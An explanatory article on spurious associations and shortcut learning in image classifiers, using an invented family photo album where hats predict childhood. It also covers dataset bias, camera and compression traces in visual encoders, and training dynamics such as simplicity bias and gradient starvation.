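# Spurious associations learned from skewed personal photo collections

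## What a spurious association is, worked through on hats and children

In machine learning, a spurious association is a link between a feature and a label that holds in a model's training data but not where people will use the model. In the textbook case, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program trained on them can learn to treat grass as a sign of "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes programs that did this and then misclassified cows in unexpected places, such as a beach.

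Personal photo collections are prone to such links because one person or household decides who appears in them, on which occasions and in what clothes. A model trained on the pictures is also trained on those decisions. Suppose a family's children wear hats in nearly all of its photographs, while the adults are mostly bareheaded. In that album, a hat is very good evidence that someone is a child. The family and its numbers are invented, and nobody has run this as an experiment, but the arithmetic is simple enough to follow in full.

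### Training, testing and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, here "child" or "adult". Its developers gather correctly labelled photographs (the training data) and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible, rather than writing the classification rule themselves. A feature is anything in the picture that could inform the answer, such as a face, the length of the legs relative to the trunk, a hat or a strip of sea. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation, reduces the average error over the training data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure takes no account of which features are spurious, so if grass in the background helps the classifier label cows correctly,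 it counts for as much as horns.

Developers normally check the result with a held-out test, on pictures they set aside at random before training. This test catches a program that has only memorised its training pictures, but it misses shortcuts because a random split gives both sets of pictures the same skew. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data and fails under harder conditions. Shortcuts fail when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

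The field's favourite story about a shortcut probably never happened. In the story, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network passed its held-out test but failed on new photographs, because the tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) traces the story to a 1992 article that already called it a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds versions that contradict each other on almost every detail. It gives the probable origin as a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the 1960s, which nobody ever settled.

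In a simpler, real case, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to classify by position, and nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape instead.

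### The arithmetic of the hats

Age makes someone a child, and a photograph shows age only indirectly, through the face and body proportions. These go with childhood in every household, so they are the core features for the label, the ones that define it wherever people use the model. A hat is a spurious feature because it only happens to accompany the label in this collection. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of the visual cues that image classifiers rely on, counts a feature as core if it is part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog. Which features are core therefore depends on the label. *DDB* (2025) uses celebrity portraits labelled blond or not blond, so hair colour is the core feature and gender is a spurious one. The two would swap if the same portraits were used to predict gender.

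The hat family's album holds 1,000 photographs, each of one person. Children appear in 400, wearing hats in 360 of them. Adults appear in 600, wearing hats in 30. The neighbours' album also has 400 photographs of children and 600 of adults, but 20% of both the children and the adults wear hats. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Here the label is child or adult and the feature is hat or no hat, so there are four groups.

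| Group | Hat family | Neighbours | Answer from the rule "hat means child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in hats | 360 | 80 | "child", right |
| Children without hats | 40 | 320 | "adult", wrong |
| Adults in hats | 30 | 120 | "child", wrong |
| Adults without hats | 570 | 480 | "adult", right |
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 930 | 560 | |

Of the 390 hats in the family's album, 360 are on children. Of the 610 bare heads, 40 belong to children. So:

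P(child given hat) = 360 / 390 ≈ 92%

P(child given no hat) = 40 / 610 ≈ 7%

A classifier that labels every person in a hat "child" and every bareheaded person "adult" gets 360 + 570 = 930 pictures right, or 93%. Labeling every picture "adult" would score 60%. The hat rule would therefore look like a decent classifier when tested on held-out pictures from the same album.

The 92% depends on how many pictures the family took of children and adults, and on how often each group wore hats. The collection has 400 pictures of children and 600 of adults, so the odds of child to adult are 2 to 3 before considering hats. Hats appear on 90% of the children and 5% of the adults, so seeing a hat multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18. That gives odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 12/13, which is about 92%.

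Among the neighbours, that factor is 20/20 = 1, so a hat does not change the odds. A person in a hat has a 40% chance of being a child, the same as anyone else in the album. The hat rule now gets 80 + 480 = 560 pictures right, or 56%, which is worse than the 60% from always answering "adult". It misclassifies all 320 hatless children and all 120 adults in hats.

The hat rule can do worse than always answering "adult" even if the neighbours do nothing odd, such as dressing only the adults in hats. The rule correctly labels children in hats, whom the constant answer gets wrong, but it mislabels adults in hats, whom the constant answer gets right. With 40% children and 60% adults, the rule therefore does better only if children wear hats at more than one and a half times the adult rate. If children and adults wear hats at the same rate, it does worse.

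In both albums, the same rule gets every hatted child and bareheaded adult right and every hatless child and hatted adult wrong. Only the sizes of these groups differ. The hatless children and hatted adults are the counterexamples, the pictures that break the association, and there are 70 of them in the family's album and 440 in the neighbours'. The rule's overall score of 93% on the family's album hides the problem because so few of the pictures are counterexamples.

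Hence the habit of reporting worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives the plain recipe: measure accuracy on each group separately and take the lowest figure. The reason for caring about the lowest figure comes out of the set-up in Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who form their groups just as the table does, one for each pairing of a label with a value of the spurious feature. They consider every test set that mixes those groups in any proportions. Overall accuracy on such a mixture is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size:

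overall accuracy = (share of group 1 × accuracy on group 1) + (share of group 2 × accuracy on group 2) + …

A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on the model's score in any household whose pictures are a mixture of the same four groups. For the hat rule that bound is zero, which it would reach in a household where every adult wears a hat and no child does. A classifier that uses faces and gets 90% right in each group would score 90% in both the family's own album and the one next door, three points below the hat rule in the first and 34 points above it in the second.

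The floor holds only while the kind of pictures in each group stays the same, but the neighbours' hatless children might all be teenagers, or sit in dim kitchens. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested this kind of change on a collection of bird pictures by altering the mix of species within the smallest group. Most of the methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

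### Who decides what is spurious

The link between hats and children in the family's album is real, and anyone who counts will get 92%. A program that will only ever sort this family's pictures from these same years could use hats and lose very little accuracy. The link becomes spurious once somebody plans to run the program on other people, or on the same children after they have outgrown their hats. Calling the link spurious is therefore a judgement about where the program will be used, which can't be settled by examining the album alone.

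Whether an association is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey intended to unify the field's vocabulary, defines a correlation as spurious when it connects the target to a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. Its running example is telling waterbirds from landbirds. The lake behind a bird is irrelevant if the bird's own characteristics should decide the answer, but if somebody wants to sort the pictures by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds really do spend more time on water) from those created by how the data was gathered. The link between hats and children could be either kind. Perhaps these parents insist on hats all summer, or the children may be bareheaded most of the time but photographed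 mainly on beach days, when they wear hats.

Researchers disagree about whether a correlation's strength should affect whether it counts as spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. In their example, the same attribute occurs with two different labels, as hats occur on both children and adults. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The objection looks right for personal albums. In a collection of thirty pictures, every child could easily be wearing a hat and every adult be without one, but that would not make hats any more useful for telling children from adults among the neighbours.

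Statisticians used the word "spurious" first, with a different meaning. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces the term through the work of Karl Pearson and Udny Yule, who developed the main interpretations of correlation and also studied cases where inference from it goes wrong. In Pearson's simplest example, three quantities are unrelated, but dividing two of them by the third produces ratios that correlate because they share a divisor. In statistics today, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third factor that drives both variables.

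A correlation can be spurious in that sense without being spurious in the machine-learning sense, and vice versa. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the other, but a person could still predict tides fairly well from brightness. The hats are the opposite case. In the hat family, being a child plausibly does cause hat-wearing, because parents put hats on their children and don't bother wearing their own, yet the link still fails for the family next door.

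Bell and Wang examined how the word "spurious" is used in 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on causation. The most common meaning, in 126 papers, was that a correlation does not generalise to new data. In 104 papers it meant that the correlation was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it led to some harm, and in 53 that the model used a cue a person would not use (a paper could count under several headings). The link between hats and children is spurious in most of these senses. Whether it does harm depends on what the model is used for. If a filter meant to keep pictures of children off a public page relied on hats, it would let through pictures of children without them.

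Generalisation is the most useful of these for a family album, but Bell and Wang fairly object that papers rarely specify which new data they mean, and that no correlation survives every conceivable change. Even faces and body proportions would mislead in an album of cartoons whose adults have large heads and short legs. Saying that a correlation "does not generalise" is therefore meaningful only if we specify where the new photos come from, such as the neighbours' house.

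Some researchers use "spurious" to describe what a model does, and others use it to describe what the data contain. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that a proper definition is difficult, and calls a correlated feature spurious only once a classifier picks it up. The feature becomes harmful if it can trigger the label when the object is absent from the picture. *Spawrious* (2023) follows the same usage and notes that spurious features are not always harmful, since people rely on context too. It is easier to call the pattern in the album an association and a model's reliance on it a shortcut. A model trained on an album that contains the association may still recognize children by their faces. If it labels a sun hat on an empty coat hook "child", it has learned the shortcut.

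## How a photographer's habits enter the data

An album can show a strong link between hats and children even if the children wear hats no more often than their parents do over a whole year. The album covers only the moments that somebody photographed and kept, and this selection can favour some combinations of people and clothes over others.

### From a moment to a labelled picture

Most moments of family life are never photographed. Someone must have a camera within reach, which is likelier on a day out than at breakfast, and must find the scene worth photographing. The photographer is usually missing from the picture, so if a father who always wears a cap takes most of the photos, the album will underrepresent adults in hats. Later, someone deletes the blurred and unflattering shots. A remaining photo becomes training data for a child-or-adult classifier only once a person or a program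 has labelled it, which may never happen to a face in deep shadow under a brim.

If x stands for a kind of moment, such as a child in a hat at the beach, then:

P(x in the collection) ∝ P(x in the world) × P(photographed, kept and labelled, given x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the total makes the shares add up to 100%. The last factor is a product of several steps, so modest preferences compound. Suppose a family is three times as likely to have a camera to hand at the beach as at breakfast, five times as likely to use it there, and twice as likely to keep the picture. A beach moment is then 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 times as likely as a breakfast moment to end up in the album.

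### A link made from nothing

Another example uses 1,000 moments in the life of an invented family, 250 in each of the four groups. Hats are unrelated to age in these moments, because half the people with hats are children and so are half the people without. The family mostly photographs its children on the beach and its adults at dinner, with the following result.

| Group | Moments | Share photographed and kept | Pictures in the album |
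|---|---|---|---|
| Children in hats | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Children without hats | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Adults in hats | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Adults without hats | 250 | 80% | 200 |

P(child given hat), in life = 250 / 500 = 50%

P(child given hat), in the album = 200 / 250 = 80%

Each photo in the album is accurate. Half the people are children and half the people wear hats, so counting children or hats separately would show nothing odd. The link between the two appears only when someone counts how many of the children wear hats.

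The size of the link depends on the ratio between the rates at which the family keeps photos of children and adults. Among photos of people in hats, the family keeps 80% of those showing children and 20% of those showing adults, which changes the odds that the person is a child from even to 4 to 1. Rates of 8% and 2% would produce the same odds in a smaller album.

A family's choice of which photos to keep creates a link between children and hats only if the family favours particular combinations of age and headwear. Separate preferences for children and for hats are not enough. If the family keeps children at four times the rate of adults, and hats at twice the rate of bare heads, it might keep 80% of photos of children in hats, 40% of bareheaded children, 20% of adults in hats and 10% of bareheaded adults. With 250 photos in each group to choose from, the album would have 200 children in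 hats, 100 bareheaded children, 50 adults in hats and 25 bareheaded adults. Children are overrepresented, but they make up 80% of both the people in hats and the bareheaded, so a hat does not help predict whether someone is a child.

A common cause can produce a similar album without any selection. Suppose half of a family's moments are sunny outings, where 80% of the people are children and 80% of children and adults alike wear hats. The other half happen at home, where both figures are 20%. If a camera recorded every moment, 68% of the people in hats would be children, compared with 32% of those without hats, because both children and hats are more common on sunny outings.

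The difference affects how the data can be repaired. When the link has a common cause, sorting the pictures by occasion removes the link. On the outings, 80% of the people in hats are children, and so are 80% of the people without hats. Sorting does little for the beach-and-dinner family, because most of the pictures that would break the link were never taken.

Real albums presumably mix the two, and selection can weaken an association as well as strengthen it. If the family with the sunny outings keeps 90% of its moments from outings and 10% of those at home, children make up 78% of the people in hats and 62% of the people without them. The gap narrows from 36 points to about 17 because nearly all the remaining pictures come from outings.

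### Forty pictures of one afternoon

Four hundred pictures sound like plenty of evidence about what children wear. They are worth much less if the family took them on ten outings, forty at each, since a child with a hat on in the first picture of the afternoon probably has it on in the other thirty-nine. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for samples that come in clumps of equal size:

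n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

Here n is the number of pictures and m the number per outing. The correlation r measures how alike two pictures from the same outing are in the respect that matters, from 0 (no more alike than pictures from different outings) to 1 (always the same). The result, the effective sample size, is the number of independent pictures that would pin down the frequency of hats equally well. With r at an assumed 0.9:

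n_eff = 400 / (1 + 39 × 0.9) = 400 / 36.1 ≈ 11

Taking twice as many pictures on the same ten outings raises the effective sample size only from 11.08 to 11.10. Spreading the original 400 over a hundred outings, four at each, raises it to 108. The correlation between pictures from the same outing, r, depends on the feature. Facial expressions change from one shot to the next and hats mostly don't, so one album can provide much more evidence about smiles than about clothing.

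With so few independent occasions, an association can arise by chance. If a child has an independent 50% chance of wearing a hat on each outing, there is a one in eight chance that the child wears one on all three of three outings. With forty pictures per outing, the album would then contain 120 pictures of the child in a hat and none without.

### Collections that a program can tell apart

The families above are invented, but large public collections do show recognisable signs of how people assembled them. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) demonstrated this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took twelve collections then used in computer vision, including Caltech 101, Corel, PASCAL 2007 and ImageNet, and trained a classifier to name the one a picture came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier could only guess, and would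 be right one time in twelve. It did much better than that using simple image descriptors, and they attributed its success to differences in scene content, photographic style and the framing of objects. They also found that a program trained to recognise cars in one collection could do well on held-out pictures from that collection but poorly on cars from another.

Researchers spent the following decade building larger and broader collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three of them: YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (a billion pictures from a web crawl). A network trained on a million pictures from each collection correctly named the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who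 could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three pretend collections at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise which collection each picture belonged to if there were few enough pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. Its success with the real collections must therefore come from differences between those collections.

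It is unclear whether those differences lie in what people photographed. Liu and He argued that faint technical traces could not be the main explanation, because accuracy stayed above 75% after they added noise, blurred the pictures or distorted the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) reply in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these tests missed a trace. Pictures in the three collections tend to have different original sizes. Training software resizes them all to one format, which leaves slight patterns that depend on the original size.

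Researchers fed computer-generated textures with no subject to three networks trained to identify which of three collections a picture came from. When the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every picture and enlarging it again before training, which partly evens out the resizing patterns, lowered the networks' accuracy by 13 to 18 percentage points. When a program grouped the pictures by content, without using information about their sources, the groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time.

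Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, took the opposite approach to the same collections, discarding nearly everything except the content. They had a model write a one-sentence caption for each picture and trained a classifier on the captions alone.

| What the guesser had to go on | Correct source, out of three | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 33.3% | |
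| Whole pictures, human guessers | 45.4% | Liu and He |
| Groups formed by content, without source labels | 47.0% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| A list of the objects present | about 52% | Zeng and colleagues |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Pictures shrunk and enlarged again | 68–72% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
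| Whole pictures, neural network | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Only the distortion left by resizing | 88–89% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

The studies used different amounts of training data, so small gaps between rows mean little. The last row weakens the case for reading the 84.7% as a measure of subject matter, because networks that saw only resizing distortion scored even higher. But Saleknia and Sabokrou go too far in calling their 47% near chance. Grouping follows whatever varies most from picture to picture, so it can miss a smaller real difference between collections. The 63.8% from captions is better evidence of how much the collections differ in what they show, because a caption contains hardly any trace of a picture's original size.

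Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes and people doing things together, with traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles among its distinguishing objects. CC and DataComp have more household items, products and graphics. The researchers suggest that the difference is probably due to YFCC's source, Flickr, where users upload personal photos, landscapes and social occasions. YFCC is therefore the closest of the three to a family album, and its images are distinctive even though they come from a great many photographers. In a single household's collection, other people's habits don't dilute the household's own, though none of these experiments tested such a collection.

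Image generators also reproduce these marks. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each collection, and a classifier correctly identified which collection a generated picture's generator had been trained on 77.6% of the time.

Taking some choices away from the photographer can weaken such habits. For ObjectNet, a test collection that Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues published in 2019, contributors photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions about where to place each one, which way to turn it and what angle to shoot from. A chair might have to lie on its side in a bedroom. This breaks up the usual pairings of object and setting, but the collection is still limited to objects that contributors owned.

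### The camera as a spurious feature

Photographers also choose their cameras and editing software, which leave traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these traces in 47 encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They first re-saved ImageNet pictures at one of six JPEG compression settings and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's numbers. With the most sensitive encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

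The camera itself was harder to test, because a classifier might guess it from the subject of the photograph. The team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their recorded camera settings, taking at most ten per user in any month so that a few prolific photographers could not dominate. No photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and the test data. To hide the subject, the team masked the central 95% of every picture, leaving only a thin border. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time with every encoder of the CLIP type (trained to match pictures with their captions), and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy rose when the team removed the mask, which they took as a sign that camera settings and subjects tend to go together.

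These traces interfere with recognition. For a second collection, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photo, an encoder had to find the other photo of the same subject among a set of pictures. All the encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photo. An encoder that was almost always right in the easier version could fall below 85% accuracy in this harder one.

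Recognising object categories showed the same pattern. The team labelled each test picture by comparing it with its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures. The test picture's JPEG setting helped when only pictures of the correct category shared it, and hurt when only pictures of the wrong categories did. Both arrangements are artificial extremes. When the settings were spread evenly over the labelled pictures, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all pictures had the same setting, so the damage depends on how camera traces line up with labels.

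A camera's traces could easily coincide with a label in a household's photos. Suppose parents photographed their toddlers with a compact camera in 2012 and now use a phone to photograph the family, who are all teenagers or adults. The old camera's traces would accompany the label "child", much as the hats do, but people looking through the album wouldn't see them.

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders register the camera. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), a largely overlapping team, proposed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders learn to do so because certain subjects in the training collections tend to come with certain settings, so the settings help a network predict the subject. They measured this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.047 between JPEG settings and object labels in ImageNet-1k,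 the common version with 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k.

Both figures are tiny, and part of each may be noise, because in a finite collection V stays slightly above zero even for unrelated categories. Unless the researchers corrected for it, chance alone would give a V of about 0.03 for the smaller ImageNet and 0.04 for the larger, which is roughly the square root of the ratio of categories to pictures. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to camera and processing traces, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two versions also differ in size and number of categories, and the training methods were not quite identical, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

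To study camera settings, the team used Re-LAION-2B, a huge web collection of captioned pictures, about 40 million of which still had their camera data attached. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as one would expect when people photograph players from the side of a pitch. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. In a random sample of 6.4 million pictures, the V between topics and combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity was 0.255. This value cannot be compared with the ImageNet figures, which concern different settings and far fewer possible combinations.

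#### Turning the correlation up

Stojnić and colleagues created the correlation artificially to test whether it causes the sensitivity. They defined 22 JPEG settings, randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k category, and re-saved every training picture. Each picture got its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The compression carried no information about the object at p = 0 and as much as the 22 settings allowed at p = 100%. V was roughly equal to p. The team trained a new network on each of seven versions of the dataset made this way.

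At p = 0, a classifier given the network's numbers could identify the JPEG setting barely better than chance, and less accurately than one given numbers from a network trained on the original ImageNet. Training on the original ImageNet therefore does seem to create some sensitivity to the setting, despite that collection's tiny V. As p rose, the setting became steadily easier to identify, as did the amount of resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture, which the team had not tied to the categories. The network had apparently become more responsive to fine pixel-level traces in general.

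Its object recognition then showed the pattern expected of a shortcut. On test pictures that the team had re-saved by the same rule as the training data, accuracy rose with p. On the original test pictures, weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but it fell increasingly as the correlations became strong. The hat rule likewise scores well on the family's own album and badly on the neighbours'.

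The effect was similar when the team tied picture size, instead of compression, to the categories, and when they used a different type of network. Linking only some of the categories to a setting, and leaving the rest random, seemed to increase the sensitivity more than linking some of the pictures in every category.

The two kinds of training seem to diverge in the networks' deeper layers, which build up the features that identify objects. All the networks encoded the JPEG setting strongly in their early layers. In the deeper layers, this information faded in the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept getting stronger in the network trained with a strong correlation.

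Most of these manufactured correlations were far stronger than any the team measured in ImageNet, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for its usual size. The experiment on Re-LAION-2B was closer to natural conditions. The team left the pictures unaltered and changed only which ones they included, as a person does when choosing photos for an album. Besides the random sample, they built two subsets of the same size (6.4 million pictures), one with a stronger link between topics and camera settings (V = 0.396) and one with a weaker link (V = 0.166). They trained networks on all three to match pictures with captions. The stronger link consistently made camera differences more disruptive to recognition, and the weaker link tended to make them less disruptive. The networks trained on the weakly linked subset were also the best at recognising objects, and those trained on the strongly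 linked subset were the worst. The results were less clear for how easily a classifier could read the camera settings from the networks.

Even when a collection contains the correlation, the team could reduce the sensitivity by randomly altering colours and blurring pictures during training. Using generated pictures instead does not easily avoid the problem, however. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network entirely on images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, all saved at one high-quality setting. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on the real ImageNet, possibly because the generator reproduces traces from the photographs it was trained on.

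## Why training prefers the easier cue

Training adjusts a classifier to minimize its average loss over the family's album, and giving the hat a lot of weight lowers that loss. A classifier that learns the hat rule has therefore not malfunctioned.

### What the average rewards

The loss is a penalty on each answer. The usual one for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Certainty in the right label costs nothing, an even guess costs 0.69, and giving the right label a 1% chance costs 4.6. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, write the objective of ordinary training as an average over all n training examples:

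average loss = (1/n) × (loss on picture 1 + … + loss on picture n)

This formula has no term for groups or for other households. Suppose a classifier can use only the hat, so it must give the same probability q of "child" to all 390 people in hats, 360 of whom are children. Their total loss, −360 ln q − 30 ln(1 − q), is smallest when q equals the frequency of children among people in hats in the album, 360/390, or 92%.

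Suppose we add a face cue that is right 80% of the time for children and adults alike, and is independent of hats within each class. Among people without hats, the cue points to "child" for 32 of the album's 40 children and 114 of its 570 adults.

P(child given no hat and a childlike face) = 32 / (32 + 114) ≈ 0.22

If hats were unrelated to age, as they are next door, the hat would drop out of the calculation:

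P(child given a childlike face) = 320 / (320 + 120) ≈ 0.73

The classifier reads the face equally well in both cases, but the family's hat habits change the more likely label from child to adult. In this album, the 80% face cue never outweighs the hat cue. Even a person in a hat with an adult-looking face is a child 75% of the time. A classifier that uses both cues perfectly therefore gives the same labels as the hat rule and scores the same 93%, with the face affecting only its confidence. To outweigh a bare head, the face cue would have to be right more than 93.4% of the time.

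The next table shows the average loss for classifiers that take their probabilities from the hat family's album.

| Cues used | Average loss, hat family | Average loss, neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (always 40% "child") | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Face only | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hat only | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Hat and face | 0.20 | 0.91 |

Only the losses in the first column affect training, and there the classifier that ignores hats has more than twice the loss of the one that uses both cues. In the second column, the classifier that ignores hats has the lower loss.

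This explains a good deal, but only if the face cue is unreliable. People can usually tell a child from an adult by the face, and a face cue that was always right would bring the loss down to zero by itself. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that networks use backgrounds and other spurious features even in tasks where the object's shape fully determines the label. Something about the training procedure must therefore favor spurious cues, in addition to the effect of minimizing the average loss.

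### Simple features and available features

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are easy to compute, even when harder ones predict as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how easy a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

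Their main artificial dataset had 50 features per example, one simple and 49 complex ones of the five-band kind, and any one of them was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled them by swapping in values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex features together left it unchanged. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

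Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly but relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the vehicle had no effect. Yet one of the four, when trained on the vehicles alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

Another of their experiments had a result that the average loss cannot explain. The researchers made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Another solution would have done better on the training objective, but training did not find it, even after a search over learning rates and other settings.

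Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified dataset with one simple feature and one three-band feature. They hypothesize, but did not prove, that the spurious features in real photographs are the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. A hat seems simpler than a face, but nobody has confirmed this by counting the pieces for each.

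It is also unclear how good a simple feature must be before it shuts out the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, describe an extreme simplicity bias in which a network in effect loses all other features if the simple ones classify the training set perfectly. Hats don't meet that condition because of the family's 70 counterexamples. However, Shah's network still favored a noisy feature that didn't meet it either.

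*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces simplicity with a broader distinction between a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In the paper's artificial data, each example starts as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, whose signs match the label with chosen probabilities. The researchers then multiply each number by a chosen factor and spread it over 100 input values. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

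Some reliance on the shortcut feature is correct here, just as some reliance on the hat is correct in the album. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only the excess:

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance is how closely a classifier's answers follow the shortcut feature, minus how closely they follow the core feature. A classifier that gives the hatless child a probability of 0.22 has no shortcut bias, because 0.22 is the correct probability for the album.

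The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut feature was equally predictive, networks favoured whichever was more available, and with enough amplification they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times, the bias towards it grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks produced the same contrast between linear and nonlinear models, under several simplifying approximations.

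A repeat of the experiment used drawings of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features and whose sizes set how available each feature was. ResNet-18, a common image network, favoured the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In a small snapshot, a wide-brimmed hat can cover more pixels than the face under it, and the beach covers more than either. But nobody sets the amplification in a real photograph, so these experiments can't rank a hat and a face in advance. A developer would have to train a network to find out.

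### How the harder cue loses its signal

Gradient starvation describes what happens during training once a classifier has learned one feature faster than the others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Training proceeds in small steps, and each picture contributes a push (its gradient). With cross-entropy loss, the push is proportional to the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label, so pictures it already gets right with confidence contribute almost nothing.

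Suppose the face cue in the hat album is now always right, but the classifier learns about hats first. At the start it gives every picture even odds, so the 1,000 pictures together raise the weight on the face cue by 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 units. Once its predicted probabilities match the hat frequencies, each picture of a child in a hat contributes only 0.08, and the whole album contributes 130 units, almost three quarters less than at the start.

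Half of those 130 units come from the 70 counterexamples, which are 7% of the album. If every child wore a hat and no adult did, there would be no counterexamples to make up for the push lost from the other pictures, and the total push would shrink towards zero as the classifier became more confident.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) shows a similar contrast in a two-dimensional example. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used one dimension and ignored the other. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference.

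They then give a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j when training has finished. Feature i starves feature j if

d zⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features overlap in the same examples and one is stronger. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, with only a small overlap between the features.

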